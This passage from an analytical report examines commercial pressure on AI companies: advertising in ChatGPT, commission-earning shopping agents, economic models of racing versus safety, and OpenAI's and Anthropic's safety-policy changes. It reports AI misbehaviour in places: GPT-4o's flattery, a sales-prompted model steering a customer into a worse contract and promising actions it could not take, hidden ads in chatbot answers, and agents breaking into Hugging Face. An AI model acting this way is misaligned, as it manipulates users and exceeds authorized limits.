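The essay leaves the fourth premise implicit, but her proposals for independent oversight rely on it. She cites Facebook as a precedent. The company promised users control over their data and a vote on policy changes. It later abolished the votes, and she writes that the Federal Trade Commission found privacy changes marketed as giving users more control had given them less. In her account, these promises eroded gradually because advertising rewarded engagement.

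The first premise has held so far. The second hasn't yet, because OpenAI would keep about 98% of its income if it lost all its advertising revenue. But a company can depend on growth it has promised to investors as well as on money it already receives. OpenAI's total revenue was flat in the autumn, so a new business that might reach $100 billion could influence its decisions long before it provides most of the company's revenue.

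The rule changes since February are weak evidence for the conclusion, because they happened before OpenAI depended on advertising, and almost any new product gains features and customers in its first year. Facebook is a single case, and an extreme one, because it had little other income. Google, a milder precedent, still labels the advertisements on its search pages 25 years after introducing them, although their format has changed a great deal.

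A different objection is that OpenAI pursued frequent use of ChatGPT before the product carried advertisements. The company was already tracking the rate at which users returned when it released its flattering GPT-4o update, and by late 2025 it also had a target for daily users. According to The Decoder's summary of a report by The Information, growth targets had begun to influence the final stage of model training, and OpenAI wanted people to log in daily instead of weekly. If subscriptions and investors' expectations are enough to create pressure for frequent use, banning advertisements wouldn't remove it.

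Hitzig cites the same history as evidence that OpenAI's principles may already be eroding. The history weakens the claim that advertising is the source of the problem, but strengthens the claim that OpenAI changes its product when growth requires it. It also doesn't clearly show how a company without advertising would behave, because OpenAI was already considering advertisements when The Information published its report.

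### Who pays for free access

OpenAI's main argument for advertising is that it lets people use good models without paying. The Media Leader quotes an OpenAI executive, Shomair, as saying that without something like advertising, the best AI is "gated by a subscription". OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told AdExchanger that the company wants people to judge its advertisements by whether they help users get things done. The company also points out that it has several other sources of income, which should make it easier to turn down a harmful advertising deal.

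Hitzig agrees that charging everyone would exclude many people. But at $1 billion a year, advertising would cover only about 2% of the $45 billion OpenAI expected to burn in 2026. OpenAI's defence and Hitzig's warning both depend on advertising becoming many times larger, because only then could it pay for free access, and OpenAI would then rely on it much more.

She proposes three alternatives. Businesses that use AI for work people used to do could pay a surcharge to fund free access, much as American telephone companies contribute to affordable service in rural areas. An independent board could have binding authority over which conversations OpenAI may use for advertising. Or users could place their data in a cooperative like Switzerland's MIDATA, whose members decide case by case whether to share their health data with researchers.

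The surcharge looks feasible at today's scale. If businesses supply half of OpenAI's $50 billion in annualised revenue, a 4% surcharge would raise $1 billion, provided few of them left for a rival. That is far too little to replace $100 billion. The board would directly address her fourth premise, because OpenAI could no longer loosen the rules alone.

### What would confirm or refute the forecast

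Hitzig would be right if advertising grew to, say, a fifth of OpenAI's revenue and the company then weakened one of its principles, for example by selling places inside answers or ending the free option without advertisements. Internal records showing that OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT because it sold more advertising, despite worse results for users, would also be strong evidence that Hitzig is right. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* notes that OpenAI may extend advertisements to other paid plans, but that would be a smaller change because the company has promised only that some ad-free plan will exist.

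The forecast would look wrong if advertising reached the same share of revenue and OpenAI kept its principles intact, particularly if it had turned down profitable formats to do so. Keeping them while advertising is 2% of revenue is very weak evidence against the forecast, because it still costs OpenAI little.

Researchers could now test whether advertising influences ChatGPT's answers by opening free accounts, randomly assigning half of them to the ad-free option, and asking both groups the same shopping questions. If ChatGPT named a brand in 20% of answers without ads and 25% with them, a thousand answers from each group would give roughly a three-in-four chance of detecting the difference.

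This test would miss a change that affected everybody, such as a chat model trained to encourage shopping. To detect that, researchers would need to repeat the same questions over several years to see whether the answers became more commercial, or compare answers about a brand before and after it started advertising.

### Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic does not allow advertising in Claude. In *Claude is a space to think*, a statement from February 2026, it promised that users would see no sponsored links beside their conversations and that advertisers would not influence Claude's answers. The statement allows Anthropic to change this policy if it explains why. Anthropic also advertised the policy during the Super Bowl.

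In a response quoted by AIChief, Altman called Anthropic dishonest and said its product was expensive and mainly for "rich people". He added that more people in Texas used ChatGPT for free than used Claude in the whole United States. Hitzig makes a similar point more mildly, noting that Claude has a small fraction of ChatGPT's users and a completely different revenue strategy. Anthropic earns about 80% of its revenue from metered business use, so refusing advertisements costs it relatively little and helps it attract customers who distrust them. The refusal is good evidence that an AI company can do without advertising when businesses pay, but much weaker evidence about what Anthropic would do with a billion users who paid nothing.

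In October 2025 Meta announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with Meta AI to choose the posts and advertisements they saw on services such as Facebook and Instagram. In its example, someone who chats about hiking might later see an advertisement for hiking boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about subjects such as religion, health, politics or sexual orientation. The change initially excluded the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea.

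Meta's assistant can therefore earn money without showing any advertisements. This makes the connection between a conversation and an advertisement harder to see, because an advertisement for the boots may appear days later in another app. OpenAI's users can at least open a menu on each advertisement to find out why they are seeing it. Meta also has a different incentive, because its assistant becomes more valuable when people reveal more about their interests, whether or not they are thinking of buying anything.

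### When the assistant earns a commission

A commission on each sale gives the assistant's maker a direct stake in what the user buys. Suppose the assistant can choose between two pairs of headphones. Pair A costs $100 and is worth $130 to the shopper, a gain of $30. Pair B costs $110 and is worth $125, a gain of $15.

| How the agent's maker earns money | If the shopper buys A | If the shopper buys B | If the shopper buys nothing |
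|---|---|---|---|
| Each shop sets its commission (2% for A, 8% for B) | $2.00 | $8.80 | $0 |
| Every shop pays 5% | $5.00 | $5.50 | $0 |
| Every shop pays $3 per sale | $3.00 | $3.00 | $0 |
| Shopper pays a subscription | no extra | no extra | no extra |

When shops set their own commissions, the assistant's maker earns $6.80 more from the pair of headphones that is $15 worse for the shopper. A uniform percentage reduces the conflict but still favours the more expensive pair. A fixed fee removes the bias between products, but the maker still earns more from any sale than from telling the shopper to keep their old headphones. Only the subscription removes the conflict entirely.

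A maker that also wants to keep its customers has a reason not to recommend B. If each subscriber is worth $100 in lifetime profit, as in the earlier subscription example, recommending B is profitable only if it raises the chance of losing the subscriber by less than 6.8 percentage points. But shoppers can leave over a bad choice only if they notice it. They are less likely to notice when an agent compares the products and places the order itself, so autonomy makes a hidden commission safer for the company.

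In September 2025, OpenAI let Americans buy products inside ChatGPT, and shops paid it a small fee on each completed purchase. The company said the fee didn't influence which products ChatGPT showed, but when several shops sold the same product, ChatGPT ranked them partly by whether they accepted payment through ChatGPT. Easier payment may well be better for the shopper, but it also earned OpenAI a fee, so no one could tell from the ranking alone which reason mattered.

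Advertising has also been moving towards commissions. Quartz (2026) reported in May that OpenAI planned to let advertisers bid per action, meaning they would pay for results such as purchases. OpenAI would still keep advertisements separate from answers, whereas an agent that earns commissions makes money from the recommendation itself.

### ChatGPT as a salesperson

ChatGPT has tended to advise shoppers rather than sell to them. *ChatGPT Can't Sell* (Tannenbaum, 2026) searched the first replies in 279 conversations in which people seemed to be asking what to buy. The conversations came from a collection covering April 2023 to July 2025 and involved several OpenAI models. About 23% of the replies contained a phrase such as "recommend" or "best option", and none contained a sales phrase such as "add to cart" or "book a demo". Among 56 people who said more explicitly that they wanted to buy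 something, 43% received a reply with a recommendation phrase, and again none received one with a sales phrase.

Newer models use phrases about buying or booking mainly when the user does. Tannenbaum examined answers to 383 shopping prompts from 2026. GPT-5.4 used such a phrase in 9.5% of its answers to prompts that mentioned a purchase or booking, and in none of its answers to prompts that asked for a recommendation.

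Counting keywords can't detect subtler selling, such as an assistant favouring an advertiser by naming its product first. Some of the 279 requests may also have been for books or films rather than things to buy. But the older conversations all predate ChatGPT's advertisements, so they provide a useful baseline. If researchers repeated the count every year with the same questions, a steady rise in sales phrases would be a reason to look more closely at OpenAI's training.

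Tannenbaum also had GPT-5-nano, a small model, answer five invented shopping problems, each once as a general assistant and once as a responsible sales representative.

| | General assistant | Sales representative |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed a concrete next step, such as a trial or order | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Clearly chose the product that fitted best | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Offered to do something it had no means of doing | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

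In one case, a customer looking for an office said they might outgrow it after six months. The sales version recommended a 24-month contract because the monthly price was lower. The general version didn't reach a clear choice. The five cases illustrate how a single instruction can change whose interests a model seems to serve, but they are far too few to estimate how often this happens, and the difference in next steps isn't statistically significant.

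Shops have a reason to want this behaviour. Tannenbaum cites an earlier field study of Javo, an agent trained on sales conversations. The study covered 14.8 million visits to 100 websites. Among visitors who engaged with an agent, Javo increased the rate of purchases or other desired actions by 21.6% compared with a general-purpose model that had the same tools. Tannenbaum wrote both studies, and his company has commercial ties to Javo, so an independent replication would be valuable.

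OpenAI began testing something similar inside ChatGPT in September 2026. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* introduced Sponsored Agents, which let a user who clicks an advertisement talk to an agent that the advertiser sponsors. 최 (2026), in *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험*, reports that OpenAI labels these conversations as advertising and separates them from ChatGPT's own answers and the user's earlier chat. These measures formally separate advice from selling, but the user still moves from one helpful chatbot to another in the same app and has to remember that the second one acts for the advertiser.

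### Whether people notice

Labels on advertisements protect people only if people see and understand them. Tang, Sun and colleagues tested this in *GenAI Advertising* (2024) with 179 participants. Participants used a chatbot with no advertisements, one that worked unlabelled personalised advertisements into its answers, or one that labelled them. They struggled to detect the advertisements and rated the answers with unlabelled ones more highly. When they learned about the advertisements, they found the practice manipulative and intrusive, and trusted the chatbot less.

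OpenAI's principles forbid advertisements of this kind, so the experiment shows what the company could gain by dropping that rule. It doesn't show that people overlook the labelled cards below ChatGPT's answers. An A/B test based on user ratings might favour answers with hidden advertising, and the damage to trust would appear only if someone exposed the advertising.

People may also trust advice less when they know its source is trying to sell them something. Tannenbaum cites research by Farmer and Harding in which clear signs of a profit motive could make people willing to pay less for products recommended by an AI system than for products recommended by a human. An honest label can therefore make a recommendation less valuable to the advertiser, which gives a company a reason to make labels less noticeable.

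The Decoder reports that some OpenAI employees defended advertising by saying that many users already assumed ChatGPT's product suggestions were sponsored. If so, those users may be more sceptical of ChatGPT's advice than they need to be, and a small label on a separate card may not reassure them about the answer above it. A better test of OpenAI's labels would be to show people real ChatGPT screens and ask them which parts a company had paid for and which product they would buy.

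## How rivalry changes spending on safety

A company may rush a release because it wants its profit sooner or because it fears that a rival will release first. Suppose a new AI product will be worth $10 billion to its maker on the day of release, and the company discounts future money at 3% a year. Delaying the release by a month for more safety testing then costs about $25 million. If a rival uses that month to take 5% of the product's customers for good, the delay costs a further $500 million. A company that would accept a $25 million loss to do the testing might therefore skip it when it has a rival.

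At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too (Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026). Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agreed but said such a deal would be very hard to enforce. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes "intense competitive pressure" on each company not to slow down alone. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies all endorsed slower development within nine hours of each other on 12 September.

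These statements are easy to make, so they are weak evidence of what the companies would do. In Fudenberg and Koh's mathematical model, two firms do research that could cause a disaster and end both firms' profits. When the risk is low compared with the profit from better technology, each firm keeps going whatever the other does. An agreement to stop then needs penalties, because each firm would gain by breaking it. When the risk is high, each firm wants to stop if the other does too, so an agreement mainly needs the firms to trust each other.

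### A simple contest

In a hypothetical contest, used here only as an illustration, each of n equal firms puts a share x of its effort into speed and the rest into safety. A firm's chance of winning is its share of the total effort that all firms put into speed, and its system is safe with probability 1 − x. A firm gains only if it wins and its system is safe.

If the prize is worth 1 and the other firms' speeds add up to Y, a firm expects to gain x(1 − x) / (x + Y). Its best choice of x follows in three steps:

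1. The gain is highest where its derivative is zero, which simplifies to Y(1 − 2x) = x².
2. Equal firms make the same choice, so Y = (n − 1)x. Substituting this and dividing by x gives (n − 1)(1 − 2x) = x.
3. Therefore x = (n − 1) / (2n − 1).

The winner's system fails with probability x, so the chance of failure is 33% with two firms, 40% with three and 44% with five, and it approaches 50% as more firms join. A single firm would win at any speed, so it could put almost all its effort into safety. In reality, it would still lose something by arriving late, but the contest does not include that loss.

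With two firms, each expects to gain 33% of the prize. If both agreed to put only 10% of their effort into speed, each would expect 45%. But either firm could then secretly raise its effort on speed to 23% and expect 54% of the prize, leaving its rival with 27%. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Axios applied the term to the AI companies in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

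### Why more firms can mean more risk

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study a similar choice in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that could do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which delays AGI but lowers the chance that it causes a catastrophe. The model assumes that being first is enormously valuable and that a catastrophe harms every firm, whoever causes it.

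In the model, dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms leads each firm to spend a larger share on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. The simple contest shows why. A firm that speeds up improves its chance of winning only by reducing its rivals' chances. The firm benefits, but the industry as a whole gains nothing and faces more danger. A firm with many rivals starts with a small chance of winning, so it has more to gain at their expense.

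When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race to achieve AGI even though doing so has a negative expected value. Suppose success would be worth $100 billion to the winner, a catastrophe would cost every firm $300 billion, and each firm's system has a 30% chance of causing one. The winner can expect to lose $20 billion (0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300), but a firm can expect to lose $90 billion if a rival wins. Each firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but would rather build it than let a rival do so. Dziuda likewise explains in an article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that firms may as well try to win, because a catastrophe would hurt them even if they stayed out.

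The simple contest has a similar turning point if every firm also loses the value of the prize when there is a failure. With n firms, the best share of speed becomes (n − 1) / (3n − 1). Each firm then expects to gain 20% of the prize's value if there are two firms, to gain nothing if there are three, and to lose 9% if there are four. But a firm that dropped out of the four-firm race would expect to lose more, 25%, even after the other three slowed down.

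Giving each firm more computing power always brings AGI sooner. If the number of firms is below the critical number, it can also make AGI safer, because firms can do more safety work while also developing AGI faster, but above that number it makes AGI more dangerous. A government that restricted computing power in a concentrated market could therefore accidentally increase the risk.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a credible promise to slow down can help everyone, because rivals respond by slowing down too. In the two-firm contest, suppose one firm binds itself to put 28% of its effort into speed instead of 33%. Its rival's best response is to drop to 32%, and the chance of failure falls from 33% to 30%. The promising firm's share of the prize rises slightly, from 33.3% to 33.7%, and its rival's rises more, to 36.3%. The promise must be binding, because the firm would do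 better to speed up again once its rival had slowed. But a promise to go down to 10% would leave the firm with only 27% of the prize.

Rivalry also gives companies a selfish reason to ask for regulation. A rule that binds everyone lets each company be more careful without falling behind its rivals, so an executive can sincerely want such a rule while competing as hard as anyone.

### How much of the hurry comes from rivalry

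In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to quantify the difference between wanting profit and fearing a rival. In the model, three companies develop AI from the point where it can automate machine learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable. Going slower gives safety research more time to reduce the danger.

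A racing company accepts another month's delay only if that month lowers the cumulative hazard, which is the risk of catastrophe added up over the whole period, by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's lead improves a company's odds of winning, and π is the winner's prize as a share of the industry's value. Companies bound by a common rule would accept a month's delay if it lowered the hazard by r. With Gan's numbers, r is 0.25%, while the reduction a racing company would require is 8.3%. Of that 8.3%, 0.25 points come from wanting profit sooner, 0.5 from each company ignoring the danger it creates for the others, and 7.5 from the contest to be first.

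| | Time to reach the final stage | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Same companies, no reward for being first | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all three | 69 months | 6% |

These results depend heavily on Gan's assumptions. The 75% chance of catastrophe from racing comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also sets the strength of the contest so that the companies race at an assumed speed, so the contest's large share of the threshold is partly a result of that choice. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, the contest accounts for about 44% of the extra risk from racing, compared with 65% in the main case. Both figures are averages, because the contest's share depends on whether the contest or the neglected danger is removed first. The model shows how rivalry could outweigh impatience,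 but doesn't measure how far it does at real companies.

Gan is less optimistic than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues about one company slowing down alone. If one of the three companies adopted the common rule's pace, the others would cut their research from 50% of their computing to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 57%. Promising a smaller slowdown can backfire, because rivals respond by slowing down only if the prize is large enough. With N companies, it must be more than N(N − 2) times what each company keeps whether or not it wins. Any prize meets this condition with two companies, but with four it must be more than eight times that amount.

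A common rule needs to include every serious competitor. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that the Trump administration objects to a pause on the grounds that China wouldn't join.

### What rivals know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an earlier model in which teams differ in ability. Each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety builds the first AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team's ability is a random number between 0 and μ, so a high μ means that ability matters more than skimping on safety. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

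Suppose no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing. The cut also adds ε/n to the team's chance of causing a disaster. These effects balance when s = μ/(en), and teams choose full safety if this is 1 or more. Teams in this model cut safety only because they care who wins, so if enmity is zero, they all choose full safety.

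The chance of disaster also depends on what teams know. The table uses the paper's formulas with μ at 2 and maximum enmity.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own ability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more risk, as in the later model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. An exception can arise when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own ability. A larger field is then more likely to include a very able team, which can win without cutting safety.

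In Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowing about rivals is dangerous because a leader that sees one close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities, because each can build a lead before its rival reacts. The results differ mostly because Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose their level of safety once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep watching and responding to each other. Both could be right about real companies, which might hurry if they learned that a rival was close behind but relax if they could see that it had slowed down.

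### Whether a third or fourth rival adds danger

Polborn, who later co-wrote *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025) that the danger is greatest with two rivals. In the paper's model, each player decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but a catastrophe follows if any player's technology crosses an unknown danger level. If the gain from winning is a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe, and a small advantage greatly raises a player's chance of winning, Polborn's formula gives a 42% chance of catastrophe with two players, 39% with three and 32% with five.

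In Polborn's model everyone's technology is used, and the least restricted one determines the danger. A player that loosens its restrictions further than everyone else adds to the risk whether or not it wins. With more players, loosening restrictions is less likely to win the prize and so less attractive. In the simple contest, by contrast, only the winner's system can fail, so a firm with many rivals has less reason to worry about the safety of its own system.

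These figures describe the safest stable outcome in Polborn's model. The outcome in which every player abandons restraint is also stable, because a player that tightened its restrictions alone would fall behind without making anyone safer.

Gan finds that the chance of catastrophe rises from 53% with two competing companies to 75% with three and 81% with four. Gan assumes here that each company brings its own computing power, but that the total danger at a given pace stays the same however many companies there are. If each new company adds its own danger instead, each may slow down as more join, but the total risk still rises in Gan's calculations for up to five companies.

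In all these models, a company is less careful when it has a rival than when it is alone. They differ on whether four companies are worse than three, depending on whether the danger comes from the first powerful system or from the most recklessly developed one. Polborn's assumption seems closer to the present market, in which several companies release similar AI models within months of each other. The single-winner models may fit better if one company pulls far ahead.

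### If nobody wins outright

So far the AI market hasn't had a single winner. OpenAI and Anthropic both have billions of dollars in quarterly revenue, and many business customers can switch between them with little notice. AGI might change this. RAND sets out one view in which rivals imitate the leader and catch up, and another in which the leader keeps its advantage permanently. Dung (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubts that the winner would gain a decisive advantage, though that argument is mostly about countries. A company's behaviour depends on whether it believes the winner would keep its lead, even if that belief is wrong.

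A less decisive contest is safer in Gan's model, where halving the effect of a lead on the odds of winning cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. But competition can cause a race even when nobody wins outright. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms earn profits continuously, and each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. Society's ability to handle AI safely improves at a steady rate, and danger arises only when capability gets ahead of that ability.

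Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 20% a year if they raced and 10% if they kept pace with safety. Both would prefer the slower pace if racing carried more than about a 10% yearly risk of disaster, but each would still be tempted to build a lead. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms always race when the risk is low and hold back when it is high, even without an agreement. At intermediate levels of risk, either racing or holding back can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. The model leaves out the disagreement among real companies about how large the risk is.

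Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can lead a firm to delay its own release so that it can learn from what happens to a rival's. They find that premature release is more likely when the firms' technologies are similar.

### Who bears the harm

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a catastrophe shared by everyone does not affect the decision to race, however large it is, because it appears identically in every player's calculation and cancels out. This holds if the danger is the same whatever a company does, but not if slowing down would make the company's own system safer. In the three-firm contest, adding a shared loss as large as the prize cuts the chance of failure from 40% to 25%.

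Most AI failures hurt the firm responsible more than its rivals. If one company's agent deletes a customer's files, the customer may move to a rival. Suppose that in the two-firm contest, the prize passes to the loser if the winner's system fails and the loser's is safe. Each firm then puts 24% of its effort into speed instead of 33%, because it can now gain from being the safe alternative. Rivalry therefore harms safety less when customers can tell whose product failed.

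A company that counts only its own losses will be less careful than society would want, with or without a rival. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms lose only their profits in a disaster, and Gan's common rule also maximises only what the companies keep. Neither calculation includes external harms, such as the deaths of people outside the industry.

### When safety work also helps a company win

The race models mostly treat safety as effort taken away from speed, but some safety work improves the product. For example, the automated check in Claude Code blocks dangerous commands and also lets the agent work longer without interruption, which customers value. Research into whether a future model might deceive its developers offers today's customers much less. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, makes the related point that different ways of selling AI can create more or less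 demand for safety (CNAS, 2026).

The simple contest can include both kinds of benefit. In one version, a fifth of the effort put into safety also counts towards speed. In the other, customers can see how safe each system is and give safety as much weight as speed. A firm's chance of winning is then its value of √(x(1 − x)) divided by the sum of those values for all firms.

| Chance of failure | Two firms | Three firms | Five firms |
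|---|---|---|---|
| Original contest | 33% | 40% | 44% |
| A fifth of safety work also adds speed | 17% | 25% | 31% |
| Customers see safety and value it as much as speed | 17% | 20% | 22% |

Both changes greatly reduce the risk, although it still rises with the number of firms. The benefit depends on customers being able to see the kind of safety that matters. They soon notice when an agent keeps breaking their software, but they can't easily see a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. A company that competes on visible reliability could even shift effort towards it and away from preventing rare disasters.

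In Gan's model, three companies keep racing even when they are required to do more safety work. When all three must use 25% of their computing for safety instead of 5%, they raise the share used for capability research from 50% to 75%, leaving none for serving customers. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%, but it would fall to 4% if the companies also had a common limit on capability research. The model probably exaggerates how much computing companies would take away from customers, because it assumes they earn nothing from current customers.

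### Lower prices and choice

Competition also has large benefits. When AI companies cut prices, their customers save money, and a user who dislikes advertising in one assistant can choose another that has none. Slower development would postpone useful products as well as dangerous ones. Development takes more than four years longer under Gan's common rule than under racing, and the model doesn't count what people would lose by waiting for, say, better medicines.

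In the simple contest, a merger that reduced three firms to two would cut the chance of failure from 40% to 33%. Society would benefit if the harm from higher prices and reduced choice were less than 6.7% of the harm from a failure. If a failure would do $1 billion of damage, the merger would prevent $67 million of harm on average, and customers in a large market could easily lose more than that through higher prices. If a failure could kill millions of people, hardly any price increase would outweigh the reduction in risk. But in Polborn's earlier model the same merger would make a catastrophe more likely, so relying on it to improve safety is risky.

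Governments may be able to encourage both competition and caution. Gan suggests treating agreements about the pace of research and safety standards differently from agreements about prices or output. Companies could then develop more dangerous capabilities at a common pace while still competing on the price of existing models. But Fudenberg and Koh note that critics warn government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies. A limit on research would make it harder for a newcomer to catch up, even if the leading companies never discussed prices.

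## Safety and release decisions made under commercial pressure

Race models explain why a company might cut safety work, but finding out whether one did requires looking at its actual decisions. Since April 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have loosened several safety rules and release plans, which critics blamed on competition or money. Both have also made cautious decisions that cost them money.

### A test for commercial influence

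Four kinds of evidence suggest that a commercial incentive influenced a decision:

1. Company documents or testimony connect the decision to customers, revenue or rivals.
2. The decision came just before or after a rival's launch.
3. The company reversed an earlier decision after customers complained.
4. No other explanation fits the facts as well.

The evidence is strong if it includes the first or third kind and other explanations leave something important unexplained. It is partial if another explanation fits about as well, and weak if we know only that a profit-seeking company might have done the same.

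The timing of a decision is weak evidence of commercial pressure on its own, because AI companies release products so often. If three rivals each had one important launch a month, at random times, about half of all weeks would contain a launch. A decision made for unrelated reasons would therefore have about a 50% chance of falling in the same week as a rival's launch.

A company may want to stay ahead of its rivals to protect its sales, or because it fears that a less careful company would take the lead. Both motives often favour the same decision, so evidence that a company was watching its rivals doesn't show which motive it had.

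| Decision | Before | After | Evidence of commercial influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI restores GPT-4o (August 2025) | Removed from ChatGPT at the GPT-5 launch | Back within a day for paying users | Strong |
| OpenAI retires GPT-4o (February 2026) | Available to paying users | Gone from ChatGPT | Partial |
| OpenAI adds a clause about rivals (April 2025) | No dangerous model released without sufficient safeguards | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases without comparable safeguards | Partial |
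| Anthropic changes its rule on delays (February 2026) | Pause if safeguards aren't ready | Firm promise to delay only in certain competitive situations | Partial |
| OpenAI shortens safety testing (reported April 2025) | Longer reviews at the time of GPT-4 | Much shorter reviews | Weak |
| OpenAI plans an adult version of ChatGPT (January 2026) | No separate version for adults | A version for over-18s in development | Weak |

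### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, a few months after withdrawing an update that made GPT-4o flatter users. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that the company reversed the removal within 24 hours because of overwhelming requests from paying customers. It brought the model back for subscribers, some of whom had become attached to its people-pleasing style, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

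OpenAI (2026) gave a similar explanation for restoring GPT-4o in its retirement notice, writing that some Plus and Pro users had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to the new model, and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. A less generous reading is that OpenAI restored a model it knew to be prone to flattery because subscribers might otherwise have left.

There is strong evidence that customer pressure caused the reversal. OpenAI admits that it responded to paying users, and it did so within a day. Concern for people whose work it had interrupted would explain part of this, but free users had lost the model too, and OpenAI didn't restore it for them. It may have excluded them because running an old model for everyone would be expensive, which is also a commercial reason. OpenAI doesn't mention cancellations in the notice, so the claim that it feared them is an inference.

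OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but kept it available to developers through the API. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that newer models offered a friendlier personality and controls for warmth. That figure may understate demand among subscribers. If OpenAI counted everyone who used ChatGPT, and about 6.5% of them paid, then roughly one paying user in 65 chose GPT-4o on a given day.

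OpenAI's retirement of the model is only partial evidence of commercial influence, since software companies routinely drop old versions that few people use. But OpenAI cited low use and a wish to focus on more popular models, and didn't mention the model's flattery. It kept the model while many subscribers wanted it and removed it once it had little commercial value.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

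OpenAI's main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, divides dangerous capabilities into two levels. A High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a Critical model could create new ones. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, and to have safeguards for a Critical model even during development.

In April 2025 OpenAI added an exception to its Preparedness Framework, under which it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets four conditions. OpenAI must confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "more protective".

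There is a reasonable argument for the clause. If two models are equally good at helping someone build a weapon, but one has strict safeguards and the other has none, an attacker will use the one without. The safeguards then prevent little harm, while honest users still have to put up with refusals.

Several small increases in risk can add up. If five companies each released a poorly protected model, and each model raised the yearly chance of a serious attack by half a percentage point, each company could call its own contribution small, although together they would add 2.5 points. If every company promised only to stay somewhat safer than the worst, the least careful company would set the standard for all of them.

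Fortune (2025) reports that critics objected to the clause and to a change in how OpenAI handles the risk that its models could spread disinformation. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and said it would address persuasion through other policies, such as limits on political campaigning.

The clause is good evidence that OpenAI considers rivals when it sets safety requirements, because the company put this in writing. It is only partial evidence of commercial influence, because the argument about attackers would apply equally to a charity. The clause also permits OpenAI to lower its safeguards but doesn't show that it has done so. Since OpenAI has to announce any adjustment, outsiders should be able to see whether it ever uses the clause for a commercially important launch.

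OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with Californian and European law. The framework rules out deploying a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level. OpenAI itself decides what level is acceptable, with advice from an internal safety group and, where available, outside experts.

The changes OpenAI has announced to its safety rules in 2026 have mostly made them stricter. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company also found early signs that its next model, Astra, might have Critical cyber capabilities. In August it announced that it would rewrite its safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI still judged the model under the existing framework and linked to the April 2025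 update.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team still exists.

### Anthropic's conditions for delay

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was originally much firmer. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The promise did not depend on what other companies did.

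In February 2026 Anthropic replaced it with commitments that depend on its competitors. These commitments apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate AI research or dramatically accelerate it. Their current version, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), covers three situations.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
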